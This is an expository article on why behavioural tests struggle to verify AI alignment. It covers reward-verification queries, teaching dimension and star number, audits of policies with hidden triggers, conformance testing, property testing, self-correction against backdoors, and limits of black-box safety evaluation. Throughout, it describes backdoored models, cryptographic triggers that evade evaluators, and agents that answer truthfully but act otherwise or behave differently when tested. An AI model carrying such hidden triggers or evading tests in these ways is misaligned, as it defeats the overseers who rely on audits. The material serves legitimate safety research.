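The test uses Amin and Singh's gambles. Suppose the human gives some state a reward of 0.6, on the scale from 0 to 1, and the tester allows a margin of 0.05. In the first environment, the robot can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the human's best state and a 45% chance of the worst. It should stay. In the second environment, the chance of the best state is 65%, so it should gamble. A robot that does both has a reward between 0.55 and 0.65 for that state. Both environments offer a similar gamble in every other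 state, each with its own odds.

A robot whose reward is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the human's in every state loses at most ε of total discounted reward in any environment. For γ = 0.99, the total can be at most 100, and the two rewards must be within 0.005 of each other in every state for this guarantee to limit the loss to 1.

Amin and Singh's experimenter has to search for the best and worst states, so the number of experiments grows with log d. Searching for the rewards in between adds about log₂(1/ε) more. A verifier already knows what each reward should be and only has to check just below it and just above it. This takes two queries, but each returns a complete policy, which for a thousand states contains 998 separate choices. A tester who had to put the robot into one state at a time would need 1,996 tests, and about twice as many if the number of states doubled. A complete policy also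 exposes any trigger, because it includes the robot's action in the trigger state. For a language model, the states would have to include every possible conversation, and nobody can collect a policy that large.

A robot with a constant reward can also pass. It is indifferent between staying and gambling, so it may happen to make the required choice everywhere. The proof excludes this case because it divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero here.

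### Results on grids and in a driving simulator

Brown and colleagues tried the preference test on a small grid-world island, where the human's reward was 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for water. Two preference queries were enough to verify any rational robot. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the other checks that it prefers crossing land to entering the water.

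In the driving simulator, the tester had no explicit reward function. An algorithm asked a simulated human to compare pairs of trajectories, and a selection of those questions became the test. One test used only six of 100 questions and correctly classified every candidate reward function as aligned or misaligned. The candidates were drawn at random around the true reward, and one counted as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on a pool of more than 1,000 questions, excluding those too close to call. Six questions could therefore replace a much longer questionnaire of the same kind, but the experiment did not include a trained driving agent.

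Accuracy was much lower in a pilot study with real human preferences, which the researchers provided themselves. The best version of the test was right 72% of the time, on a set of candidates meant to be about half aligned. The researchers labelled a candidate as aligned if its optimal trajectory looked reasonable to them. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores situations that a reasonable driver would rarely reach, so some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels rather than from the test.

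### When the assumptions fail

Assuming rationality helps because it ties what the robot does in one situation to what it will do in others, though the assumption alone excludes no behaviour, since every policy is optimal for a constant reward. Brown and colleagues proved that a tester who can only sample actions and can't assume rationality cannot verify exact alignment with any finite number of queries, even with finitely many states and actions. Their counterexample is a robot that acts at random, which always has some chance of passing a finite test. A tester who accepts a small failure probability can still stop, given a lower bound on the exposure rate p. In Brown and colleagues' random grids, the most accurate action-based method checked what the robot would do along especially informative trajectories. It was nearly perfect but occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

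A weaker form of rationality may be enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only a declared limit on how far each agent falls short of optimal. Each agent's behaviour then puts linear conditions on the reward, and adding agents can shrink the set of rewards that meet them all but never enlarge it. With enough coverage, finitely many imperfect agents can narrow the set almost as far as a perfect one would. However, if an agent's declared limit is too low, its conditions may exclude the true reward.

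Rational agents also act on beliefs, and the tests above assume that the robot knows how each environment works. If it misjudges the odds of a gamble, its choices will mislead observers about its reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that unknown beliefs can make an agent's choices unpredictable even when observers know what it is trying to achieve. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly what treatments A and B do for its usual patients. It then has to treat people taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Depending on the causal model it has learned, it may expect treatment A to do anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than B, where outcomes range from 0 to 1. All of these models fit its past behaviour, so observers can't predict which treatment it will choose. Watching it in more environments narrows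 the range. But if the AI is pursuing some proxy for the intended outcome, and observers know nothing about how the two are related, its past behaviour doesn't narrow the range at all.

Questions about rewards and preferences work only if the robot answers truthfully. A delivery robot that gives the right answers about lawns would pass even if it then drove across them. Watching what the robot does avoids this problem, unless it behaves differently when it is being tested.

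The robot's reward must also stay the same. If it can change at every time step, each step adds its own ambiguity. Shehab and colleagues give an efficient, exact algorithm for finding the reward that explains the observed policy with the fewest changes. But that reward may be wrong, and test data can't reveal a change that happens after the test.

Brown and colleagues regard the shared features as their biggest assumption. If the delivery robot's reward also depends on flowerbeds, but neither question includes any, the robot can pass whatever weight it gives them. Shehab and colleagues can look for the smallest set of features that explains the policy, rather than relying on a given list. This method again favours simple explanations.

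For language models, researchers have to choose the features themselves. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained to be less toxic. They compared its outputs with those of the original model and assumed that its reward was a weighted sum of features from a fixed encoder. Their probability distribution over the weights narrowed as they added data. When they trained the original model on the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. But a narrowing distribution only compares weightings of the chosen features, so it can't show that no relevant feature is missing. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) still describes the question of when observers can identify a language model's reward from its behaviour as a key open one.

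A tester can always add features, but this raises the number of queries. To represent "get the coin, except on level 4,817", the list needs a feature that marks that level. To allow for an exception on any level, it needs a separate feature for each one, so k, the limit on reward queries, is at least the number of levels.

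## When does the number of tests grow as fast as the number of goals?

Suppose the coin game has 1,000 levels that the agent never played in training. The goal space contains "get the coin" and 1,000 rivals: "get the coin, except on level 1", "get the coin, except on level 2" and so on. That makes N = 1,001 hypotheses, and log₂ N is about 10. If the agent wants the coin, it takes the coin on whichever level the tester picks, and each test rules out only the rival with an exception on that level. After 999 levels, "get the coin" and one rival remain, and only the last level can separate them, so the tester needs 1,000 tests, which is N − 1.

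Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help. An agent with the intended goal gives the same answer every time, so its answers provide no information about which test to run next.

The halving argument requires tests that rule out a large share of the remaining hypotheses whatever the result, and this game has no such tests. If the agent leaves the coin alone on level 312, that one test identifies the agent's goal, but only one of the 1,001 hypotheses predicts that result. If all the hypotheses are equally likely, the first test yields about 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with one bit from a test that splits them evenly.

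The formula for random tests still holds, but the exposure rate p is now only 1/(N − 1), so it gives 11,514 tests for δ = 0.01. Testing the levels in order takes only 1,000 tests because it avoids the repeats that occur in random draws.

A tester who already trusts the agent needs fewer tests, but the number still grows in proportion to N. Suppose the tester starts out 90% sure that the agent has the intended goal and divides the other 10% equally among the rivals. To become 99% sure, the tester needs 910 of the 1,000 levels. Researchers disagree about whether training could plausibly produce goals like these, but as long as the tester keeps them in the goal space, ruling out each one takes about one test.

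### What a teacher would have to show

Learning theorists call this construction the singletons plus the empty concept. A concept assigns yes or no to every input. Over m inputs, there are m singletons, each of which assigns yes to one input and no to all the others. The empty concept assigns no to every input. If "yes" means that the agent misbehaves, the empty concept is the aligned goal and the singletons are its rivals.

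Goldman and Kearns measure how hard such a class is by its *teaching dimension*, the number of well-chosen examples that a teacher needs to single out the most demanding concept in the class C:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest set of examples that fits only c).

Teaching a singleton takes one example, the positive one. Teaching the empty concept takes all m examples because, as *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) points out, any m − 1 negative examples still fit one of the singletons. Goldman and Kearns also proved that no class of N concepts has a teaching dimension above N − 1, so by this measure no goal space of the same size is harder than the coin game.

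In the worst case, a tester who has to find out which hypothesis is true needs at least as many tests as a teacher who already knows and only has to show it. The teacher's worst-case number of tests is called the teaching dimension. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, use it to judge algorithms that learn a person's preferences by asking questions. An algorithm that asks only a few more questions than the teaching dimension can't be improved much.

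One example is enough to prove that the agent has an exception, but proving that it has none takes 1,000. Goldman and Kearns found that a single concept always causes a gap this large. If a class of N concepts has a teaching dimension of N − 1, removing that concept lowers the teaching dimension to 1. In the coin game, the concept is "get the coin".

Even a tester who knew that the agent had an exception may need 999 tests to find it, while a teacher who knows the right level needs only one. The *extended teaching dimension* takes account of this by including patterns of answers that fit no concept in the class. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (Beros, Gao and Zilles, 2016) defines it as the number of inputs that is enough, for any pattern of answers, to leave at most one matching concept. If the class contains the 1,000 rivals but not "get the coin", an agent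 that takes the coin on every level matches none of them. It takes 999 of its answers to leave only one rival, so the extended dimension is 999 although the ordinary one is 1. Tibor Hegedüs proved that the extended dimension is closely tied to the number of queries a learner needs.

The recursive teaching dimension is a more optimistic measure, and it is only 1 for the singletons plus the empty concept, as *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) explains. It assumes that the easy concepts are taught first and then removed from the class. Each singleton needs one example, and once the singletons are removed, only the empty concept is left, so it needs no examples. A learner can reason this way only with a cooperative teacher, who would have shown the exception if there were one. Someone who had planted a trigger in an AI system could be that teacher, but for a goal that emerged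 in training, there may be nobody who knows where the exception is.

The coin game is hard because each rival's exception leaves its predictions on all other inputs unchanged, not because there are many rivals. Goldman and Kearns describe another class in which each concept again has an input of its own, but a few further inputs spell out the concept's number in binary. With 1,024 such rivals there are ten further inputs, so a tester can identify the rival in ten tests. An aligned hypothesis that predicts no on everything would give the same ten answers as the rival numbered zero, and an eleventh test, on that rival's own input, would separate them. So 1,025 hypotheses take 11 tests, even though every rival still has its private exception. A misaligned goal that shows up in many small ways is therefore easy to find, even among many others.

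### The star number

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, give a way to measure this pattern in any class of hypotheses. A star consists of a central hypothesis h₀, inputs x₁, …, x_s, and other hypotheses h₁, …, h_s, where each hᵢ disagrees with h₀ on xᵢ but on none of the other listed inputs. The *star number* is the size s of the largest star in the class, or infinity if there is no largest one.

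The coin game has a star number of 1,000, with "get the coin" at the centre. Without that hypothesis the star number is still 999, because any rival can serve as the centre for the other levels. Adding hypotheses to a goal space never lowers its star number, so a goal space that contains a large star needs many tests even if its other hypotheses are easy to tell apart.

The agent that breaks a rule for at least x dollars has a star number of only 2. Among any three offers, at least two are on the same side of x. Any threshold that changes the agent's response to the one farther from x also changes its response to the nearer one, so no hypothesis can disagree on the farther offer alone. This is why a million thresholds took 20 tests.

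Now suppose the agent breaks the rule only for offers within some band, which can be as narrow as a single amount. If offers can be any amount, the star number is infinite, because any number of offers can each have their own band. Requiring a minimum width makes it finite. If the band must cover at least 1% of the range of possible offers, Hanneke and Yang's bounds put the star number between 200 and 202. The star consists of offers slightly more than half a band apart, so a band centred on one doesn't reach its neighbours. The star number allows for the least convenient set of available tests. A tester who could make only those 200 offers would need all of them to confirm that the agent never breaks the rule, while one who could choose freely would need about 100, because offers spaced 1% apart leave no room for a band in between.

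Hanneke and Yang used the star number s to bound how many answers a tester needs to find a hypothesis that is wrong in at most a share ε of situations, under the worst possible distribution of situations. If the answers are free of errors and the true hypothesis is in the class, the tester needs at least min(s, 1/ε) answers and at most s·log(1/ε), up to constant factors. When s is finite, each further digit of accuracy eventually adds at most a roughly fixed number of tests, whereas when s is infinite, each further digit makes the minimum ten times larger. Researchers had proposed several other measures of how much a learner gains by choosing its own questions, and Hanneke and Yang showed that almost all of them equal the star number in the worst case.

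The VC dimension, the standard guide to how many random examples a learner needs, does not capture this problem. It is the largest number of inputs on which the hypotheses in a class produce every possible combination of answers. For the coin game it is 1, because no hypothesis makes an exception on two levels. With a value this low, a learner can get most levels right after very few examples by predicting that the agent always takes the coin. However, that prediction will be wrong on the one level that matters if that is where the agent makes an exception.

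### Hidden branches

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) extends the argument to a tester who may guess, and to queries that can each expose several candidates. One of M equally likely candidate policies is the real one. Each query has a normal answer, which all but at most b of the candidates would give. After n queries, the tester names a candidate. The proof has three steps.

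1. As long as every answer is normal, the tester learns nothing except which candidates would have answered differently. The n queries they would make in that case can expose at most nb candidates.
2. The real policy is one of those with probability at most nb/M. Assume, generously, that the tester then always identifies it.
3. Otherwise every answer is normal, and at least M − nb candidates remain, all equally likely. The best guess is right with probability at most 1/(M − nb).

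The probability of success is therefore at most

nb/M + ((M − nb)/M) × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M.

To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the tester needs at least ((1 − δ)M − 1)/b queries, where M is the number of candidates and b is the most candidates one query can expose. This limit also holds if the tester chooses queries at random. With a million candidates and δ = 0.1, the minimum is 899,999 queries if each can expose one candidate, and 900 if each can expose a thousand. If a query can separate half a million candidates from the rest, the formula gives a minimum of two, so the higher logarithmic limit of 20 yes/no tests applies instead.

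The paper's worst-case example is an environment with M corridors, where the agent starts by going down one at random. Candidate i takes an unusual action all along corridor i and the ordinary action everywhere else. Every action earns the same reward, so all the candidates are optimal, and an auditor can't learn anything from their scores. Each query reveals exactly how likely the policy is to take each action in one state the auditor chooses. Even so, to have a 90% chance of naming the right candidate, the auditor needs 14 queries for 16 corridors, 921 for 1,024 and 899,999 for a million.

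Auditors often see a single action per query instead of the exact probabilities. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any of M states contains a trigger. Let β be the divergence between normal behaviour and behaviour at a trigger, which is the average evidence per observation. If the auditor spreads n samples evenly over the M states, each state gets about n/M of them, so the evidence against a trigger in any one state is about nβ/M. The auditor therefore needs on the order of M/β samples.

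Shihab and colleagues calculate that this lower limit is on the order of 2.56 million samples when there are 1,024 possible triggers and an action occurs 50% of the time normally and 52% at the trigger. Their conservative estimate for a detector that scans every state is about 89 million samples. They also applied the formula to policies they had trained to navigate a simulated maze. With 160 candidate trigger points, the limit was on the order of 320 samples for a large shift in the agent's movements and 8,000 for a shift one-fifth as large.

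The proposed remedy is to reduce the number of candidates during training by penalising a policy for differing from a trusted reference policy. The difference is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions of state visits and action choices, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the penalty has weight λ and training comes within α of the best penalised score, the trained policy differs from the reference by at most α/λ. On a 6-by-6 grid with 252 equally good routes and α = 0.01, a weight of 0.02 left 16 routes and a weight of 0.1 left only the reference.

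The method needs a reference that someone has already found trustworthy. It also handles rare exceptions poorly. A policy that deviates in one corridor out of a million differs from the reference by at most a millionth, so at α = 0.01 the weight would have to exceed 10,000, even though the reward only ranges from 0 to 1.

### Which hypotheses does each answer remove?

An audit can be short even when many policies are equally good. Shihab and colleagues compare the corridors with an agent that takes one of the shortest routes between opposite corners of a square grid. An 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 such routes. The auditor asks what the agent does in the first square, follows that move, asks again, and knows the whole route after 14 queries. With 3,432 corridors, the auditor needs 3,088 queries for a 90% chance of success. A 20-by-20 grid has about 35 billion shortest routes, and 38 queries are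 enough.

The two cases differ in how many candidates share each answer. Half of the shortest routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer rules out half of them. A query about a corridor, however, tests only one candidate.

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, prove that an evaluator cannot in general recognise the hard cases from summary statistics, such as how often tests trigger bad behaviour or how varied the answers are. They study image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Here the trigger is a small pattern in the corner of the image that makes the classifier output a target label. The tester knows that the classifier is one of H possible ones. There are H possible triggers, and each works on exactly one of the classifiers. The tester applies triggers, sees which label comes back, and has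 to find the trigger that works.

Hwang and Seok construct two families of classifiers, FAST and SLOW. Each trigger has the same success rate on a classifier in FAST as on its counterpart in SLOW. Averaged over all the classifiers, each trigger also produces each label as often in FAST as in SLOW. Yet with 24 classifiers, FAST takes 4 queries in the worst case and SLOW takes 7.

The families differ only in how 16 of the 24 classifiers respond to eight of the triggers. Those responses are always label 1 or label 2, neither of which is the target. In FAST, each trigger's label gives one binary digit of the classifier's number, so four well-chosen triggers reveal all four digits. In SLOW, the 16 classifiers form two groups of eight. The first of the eight triggers gives label 1 on the first classifier in group A and label 2 on the other seven, and it does the reverse in group B. The second trigger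 singles out the second classifier in each group in the same way, and so on. As in FAST, each trigger gives each label on eight of the 16 classifiers.

The first query splits the 16 classifiers evenly in both families. In FAST, the next query halves the remaining eight. In SLOW, if the first answer is label 2, seven classifiers from group A and one from group B remain. From then on, a query can separate only one member of group A from the others, so in the worst case the tester works through them one at a time. Because the first query is equally informative in both families, an evaluator who judged the tests by their first results would expect the two audits to take equally long.

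The gap widens quickly as H grows. FAST takes log₂(2H/3) queries, while SLOW takes H/3 − 1 when there are at least 12 classifiers. The last row of the table applies these formulas to a much larger family.

| Possible classifiers H | FAST | SLOW | Either family, yes/no answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

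In the last column, the tester records only whether the trigger worked, so each query checks a single classifier and both families need H − 1 queries, much as in the coin game. All of FAST's advantage comes from answers that a pass/fail record would discard. An evaluator of an AI system may also gain a great deal by recording how the system did a task as well as whether it passed, but only if the rival hypotheses predict different details. If a rival matches the aligned goal in every detail except at its trigger, the extra detail does not help rule it out.

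The gap remains even if the tester accepts some failures. At a failure probability of 10%, the largest SLOW family in the table still needs at least 471,859 queries. The gap also remains when the tester doesn't have to single out one classifier. In a variant where every classifier has two working triggers and the tester needs only one, the figures for that size are 19 and 262,144.

Hwang and Seok also trained real networks to behave in these ways, one for each classifier in both families, at sizes 12, 24 and 48. All 6,048 responses to the test image were as intended, so the figures in the first three rows apply exactly to those networks. Each network still classified at least 94.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.1% for the network they started from.

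To predict how many tests an audit will take, an evaluator has to know which hypotheses each possible answer would rule out, both on its own and after earlier answers have ruled some out. Neither the number of hypotheses nor the overall pattern of results is enough.

### Machines with a memory

The triggers so far have been single inputs. If a system remembers earlier inputs, its trigger can be a whole sequence of them, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Engineers who check hardware and communication protocols have studied this problem for decades as conformance testing. They model the system as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of finitely many states. The current state and the input together determine the output and the next state. The tester enters inputs and observes the outputs to check whether the machine behaves as specified.

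Edward Moore, who showed in 1956 that no finite experiment can exclude every other machine, also described machines that work like combination locks. Suppose the specification is a machine with ten keys that always answers "locked". This machine needs only one state, while a lock that opens after a certain six-digit code needs six, to track how many correct digits it has received in a row. There are a million possible codes, and each keystroke can complete at most one of them. If the machine keeps answering "locked", the tester has to press at least a million keys to be sure that no code opens it.

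The logarithm of the number of machines does not indicate this. A machine with six states, ten inputs and two outputs has 60 combinations of state and input, with 12 possible results for each, so there are at most 12⁶⁰ such machines. If each test could halve the number of machines remaining, 216 tests would be enough.

A tester therefore has to limit which machines to consider. Engineers call this set of machines the fault domain, and it has the same role as a goal space. According to Vaandrager and Melse's *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024), the most widely studied fault domain contains every machine with at most m states. If the specification has n states, the tester allows for up to m − n extra states. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes m − n as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the machine.

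M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found the classic way to build a set of tests that catches every fault in this domain. The tester brings the machine into each state in the specification and, from there, tries every sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs, in case one leads to an extra state. The tester then enters further inputs to check that the machine is in the right state. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) puts the worst-case length of such a set on the order of q^(m−n+1)·n³ for a machine with q possible inputs. The six-digit lock has five extra states, so the first factor is 10⁶, which is the number of possible codes.

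The length is polynomial in the size of the specification but exponential in the number of extra states, and the step that causes the exponential growth is unavoidable. A single hidden yes/no variable can double the number of states, since the machine may be in any of its old states with the variable on or off. Vaandrager and Melse mention a model of the network software in the FreeBSD operating system, with 55 states and 13 inputs. To allow for one hidden variable there, the tester would have to assume up to 55 extra states and try 13⁵⁶, or about 10⁶², sequences from each state.

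Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on how hard the states are to reach. They assume that a short list of known input sequences, followed by at most k further inputs, can bring the machine into any of its states. For the FreeBSD model and k = 2, this allows machines with up to 9,309 states. They prove that two standard ways of building tests already catch every fault in this much larger domain. The tester tries three further inputs from each of the 55 known states, about 120,000 combinations in total, and then checks where each one leads. Although the domain contains far more machines, the number of tests depends on k.

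The assumption excludes any fault more than k inputs away from a state the tester already knows, however simple the fault. Combination locks and language models that misbehave only after a particular long phrase both have faults of this kind. To include the six-digit lock, the tester has to set k to 5, which again requires the million sequences.

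## What can random sampling and property testing rule out?

Ruling out a six-digit combination lock takes a million sequences because the tester wants to be sure about every one. A tester who can tolerate mistakes on a small share ε of inputs needs far fewer tests. Suppose the coin game has a million untried levels and the agent may ignore the coin on any set of them, which makes 2^1,000,000 hypotheses. The tester has to run all million levels to be sure that the agent never ignores the coin. But if the agent ignores it on more than 1% of the levels, a random sample of 461 has a 99% chance of including a level where it does. An agent that ignores the coin on fewer levels may still pass.

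In *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron define property testing as deciding whether a function has some property or is ε-far from every function that has it. A function is ε-far if it differs from each of those functions on more than a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by a chosen probability distribution. The tester should, with high probability, accept functions that have the property and reject those that are ε-far. It may give either answer for functions in between.

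In the coin game, the tester knows the right answer on every level. A tester can check some properties without knowing the right answers, by comparing the function's outputs with each other.

### The linearity test

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised the best-known property test, and the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describe their 1993 paper as the unofficial beginning of the field. The test applies to functions that take a string of d bits and return one bit. Such a function is *linear* if it adds up a fixed subset of the input bits and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. There are 2^d linear functions, one for each subset.

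Linear functions are also exactly those for which f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), where strings are added bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Each round of the test checks this equation once:

1. Pick two strings x and y at random.
2. Query f on x, on y and on x + y.
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), and reject otherwise.

For example, let f add the first and third bits of a three-bit string. If x is 110 and y is 011, then x + y is 101. The outputs for x, y and x + y are 1, 1 and 0, and the equation holds because 1 + 1 = 0.

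A linear function passes every round. The harder part is to show that a function that nearly always passes must be close to a linear one. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, presents a short proof. Give each linear function a score, equal to the share of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the share on which f disagrees. The squares of the scores always add up to 1, however many linear functions there are. The probability that f passes one round turns out to be

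1/2 + 1/2 × (the sum of the cubes of the scores).

Each cube is a square times a score, so the sum of the cubes can't exceed the highest score. If f passes with probability at least 1 − ε, the highest score is at least 1 − 2ε, so f disagrees with the linear function that has that score on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

So a function that is ε-far from linear fails each round with probability above ε. After ln(1/δ)/ε rounds, the chance that it has passed them all is at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is again 461 rounds, or 1,383 queries, regardless of the length of the strings. Identifying the linear function takes d queries, because each yes/no answer at best halves the 2^d possibilities. For strings of a million bits, that is a million queries, compared with 1,383 to test for linearity.

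The test therefore doesn't show whether f is close to the particular linear function the tester wants. If the tester knows that function, they can compare its outputs with f's on random inputs, which takes another 461 queries at the same ε and δ.

### What passes

Suppose a linear function of 1,000 bits has its output flipped on one string. Each round of the linearity test queries three strings, so the chance that it queries the altered one is at most 3 in 2^1,000. The altered function will almost certainly pass any feasible number of rounds. It is well within ε of a linear function, so the definition allows the tester to accept it, and the result isn't a flaw in the test.

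But ε measures how often a system goes wrong, not how badly. By this measure, an agent that empties its user's bank account in one situation out of a million is closer to aligned than an agent that misspells a word in 1% of its replies. The tester can choose a distribution that gives more weight to situations where mistakes would do serious harm, such as those involving bank accounts. That helps only if the tester can tell in advance which situations those are. Even then, a single trigger among many such situations may be too rare to find.

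Property testing therefore cannot rule out a mimic hypothesis whose trigger is rare enough. For some functions, however, the tester can make the trigger harmless without finding it.

### Correcting a function without finding its errors

Suppose that f agrees with a linear function g on all but a share ε of inputs, and that someone wants to know g(x) for a particular string x. They can pick a random string y and compute f(y) + f(x + y), rather than query f on x itself, where f may be wrong. Because g is linear, g(y) + g(x + y) = g(x), so the result is right whenever f is right on both y and x + y. Each of those strings, taken alone, is uniformly random even if an adversary chose x, so f is wrong on each with probability at most ε. The result is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

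This procedure is called *self-correction*. With ε = 0.01, one attempt is right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 attempts is wrong less than once in ten million. If f has a trigger at x, the procedure almost never queries f there, so the trigger almost never affects the answer.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this idea against backdoors. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen filings. The seller could have built the model to approve a fraudulent filing when the address is changed slightly, such as from "Street" to "St." Goldwasser and other co-authors proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who can't break standard cryptography. The 2024 paper compares removing such a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

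Goldwasser and colleagues' simplest result is for a model that predicts a number from d measurements, where the true number is close to a linear function of those measurements. They draw two random points that lie on a straight line with x, each uniformly distributed over all inputs when considered alone. They can't use y and x + y here, because x + y may fall outside the range of possible inputs. The model is probably accurate at both points, so the line through its two predictions gives an estimate at x. They repeat this several times and take the median estimate. The procedure needs no labelled data and the number of queries doesn't depend on d, whereas training a new linear model would require labelled examples in proportion to d.

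The two points tend to be far from x, so small errors in the predictions become large errors in the estimate. With 1,000 measurements, the model must be within 0.00005 of the correct value on nearly all inputs to guarantee an estimate within 1. If the noise in the true values is benign, a refined version of the method reduces the growth in error, but only from a factor of about d to about d^0.9. For polynomials, the method uses more points on the line, and the error can grow exponentially with the degree.

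For some functions of bits, including shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. The true function's non-zero scores, in the sense used in the linearity proof, must all be fairly large. A backdoored model that is accurate on average has to share those large scores, whatever it does at its trigger. The method uses the suspect model only to identify which scores are large, then estimates their values from trustworthy data. The resulting model is practically the same whether or not the seller planted a backdoor.

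These techniques require only good average accuracy from the model, which a buyer can check on random examples. But they also require a task in which some known rule ties the right answer on one input to the right answers on random others. Averaging the model's answers over slight variations of an input can't replace such a rule, because an attacker can corrupt all the nearby inputs without noticeably lowering the average accuracy. For most requests to a language model, it is hard to see what the rule would be. For example, the right reply to a question about medication doesn't follow from the replies to two random prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems.

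### How long does it take to meet a rare trigger?

Without such a rule, the tester has to come across the trigger. If it turns up in a share ε of random tests, the earlier formula for random tests applies, with ε as the exposure rate. There is only one trigger to meet, so the ln N term drops out:

n = ln(1/δ) / ε.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3,000 tests for a trigger with a frequency of one in a thousand and about three million for one with a frequency of one in a million.

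Conversely, after n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After three million clean tests, the rate could still be close to one in a million, which would mean about a thousand failures a day at a billion queries a day. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the tester might want 95% confidence that the expected number of failures over the system's life is below one. That takes about three times as many tests as the system will ever receive queries, which is rarely practical.

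### When deployment differs from the tests

All these figures assume that the trigger is as common in the tests as in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely drives in snow during testing and is then sold to someone who lives where it snows all the time. Similarly, a language model's test set may contain few toxic messages, although some users write almost only toxic messages.

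Let ε be the trigger's frequency in the tests and q its frequency in deployment. Let L be the amount by which the average loss on trigger inputs differs from the average loss elsewhere, with losses between 0 and 1. Srivastava considers a passive evaluator, who draws n random tests and then estimates the average loss in deployment. For any method of estimation, there is a case in which the expected error is at least

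(qL/4) × (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The proof compares a safe model with one that fails on the trigger. Their average losses in deployment differ by at least qL. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, no test hits the trigger, and the two models give identical answers. The evaluator must then give both the same estimate, which is off by at least qL/2 for one of them. If each model is equally likely to be the real one, the estimate is that far off at least half the time in such cases, which gives the factor of one quarter.

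Suppose it snows on one in 10,000 test drives, the buyer drives only in snow, and the car always fails in snow and never otherwise. After 1,000 test drives, the bound on the error is 0.23, on a scale where 1 means failing on every trip. The bound falls to about 0.00001 after 100,000 drives, because by then the evaluator has almost certainly seen snow.

Even then, seeing the failure isn't enough to predict how often it will happen. If it snows in 1% of test drives and the car fails only in those drives, every time, the measured failure rate is 1%. For the buyer, who always drives in snow, it is 100%. An evaluator who realises that snow is the cause can correct the estimate for a snowy region, but more tests from the same distribution will only measure the 1% more precisely.

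An adaptive evaluator can choose any query in the light of earlier answers. To show that this needn't help, Srivastava scatters the triggers by a random rule under which every new query has the same chance ε of being a trigger, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. After n queries, the chance of having hit one is at most nε, and the worst-case expected error is at least

(εL/4) × (1 − nε).

When one input in a million is a trigger, 100,000 carefully chosen queries reduce this bound by only a tenth, but the bound is tiny, at about L/4,000,000. The random rule makes triggers as rare among deployment inputs as among test inputs, so it can't produce a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. The bound is therefore a concern mainly where one failure would be a disaster.

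To get both at once, Srivastava turns to cryptography. The model misbehaves only on inputs that satisfy a secret equation. Whoever holds the key can make every deployment input satisfy it, while an evaluator without the key has a negligible chance of producing even one such input in any feasible amount of time. This holds only while the evaluator has no way to compute the secret function. (A separate bound covers evaluators who can probe the model's internals.)

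### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

Pass/fail results don't show how close a system came to failing. A language model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 1% chance of answering it, or a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow predictably with the size of the set, so evaluators can use a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

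In their model, the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst query out of 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst out of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the model predicts that it will halve again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a failure probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 should have one of 10⁻¹. An evaluator who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would very probably have seen no failures. Jones and colleagues transform the ten highest probabilities so that this relationship becomes linear, then fit a straight line to them.

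Tests of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When forecasting the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, the method came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of its forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

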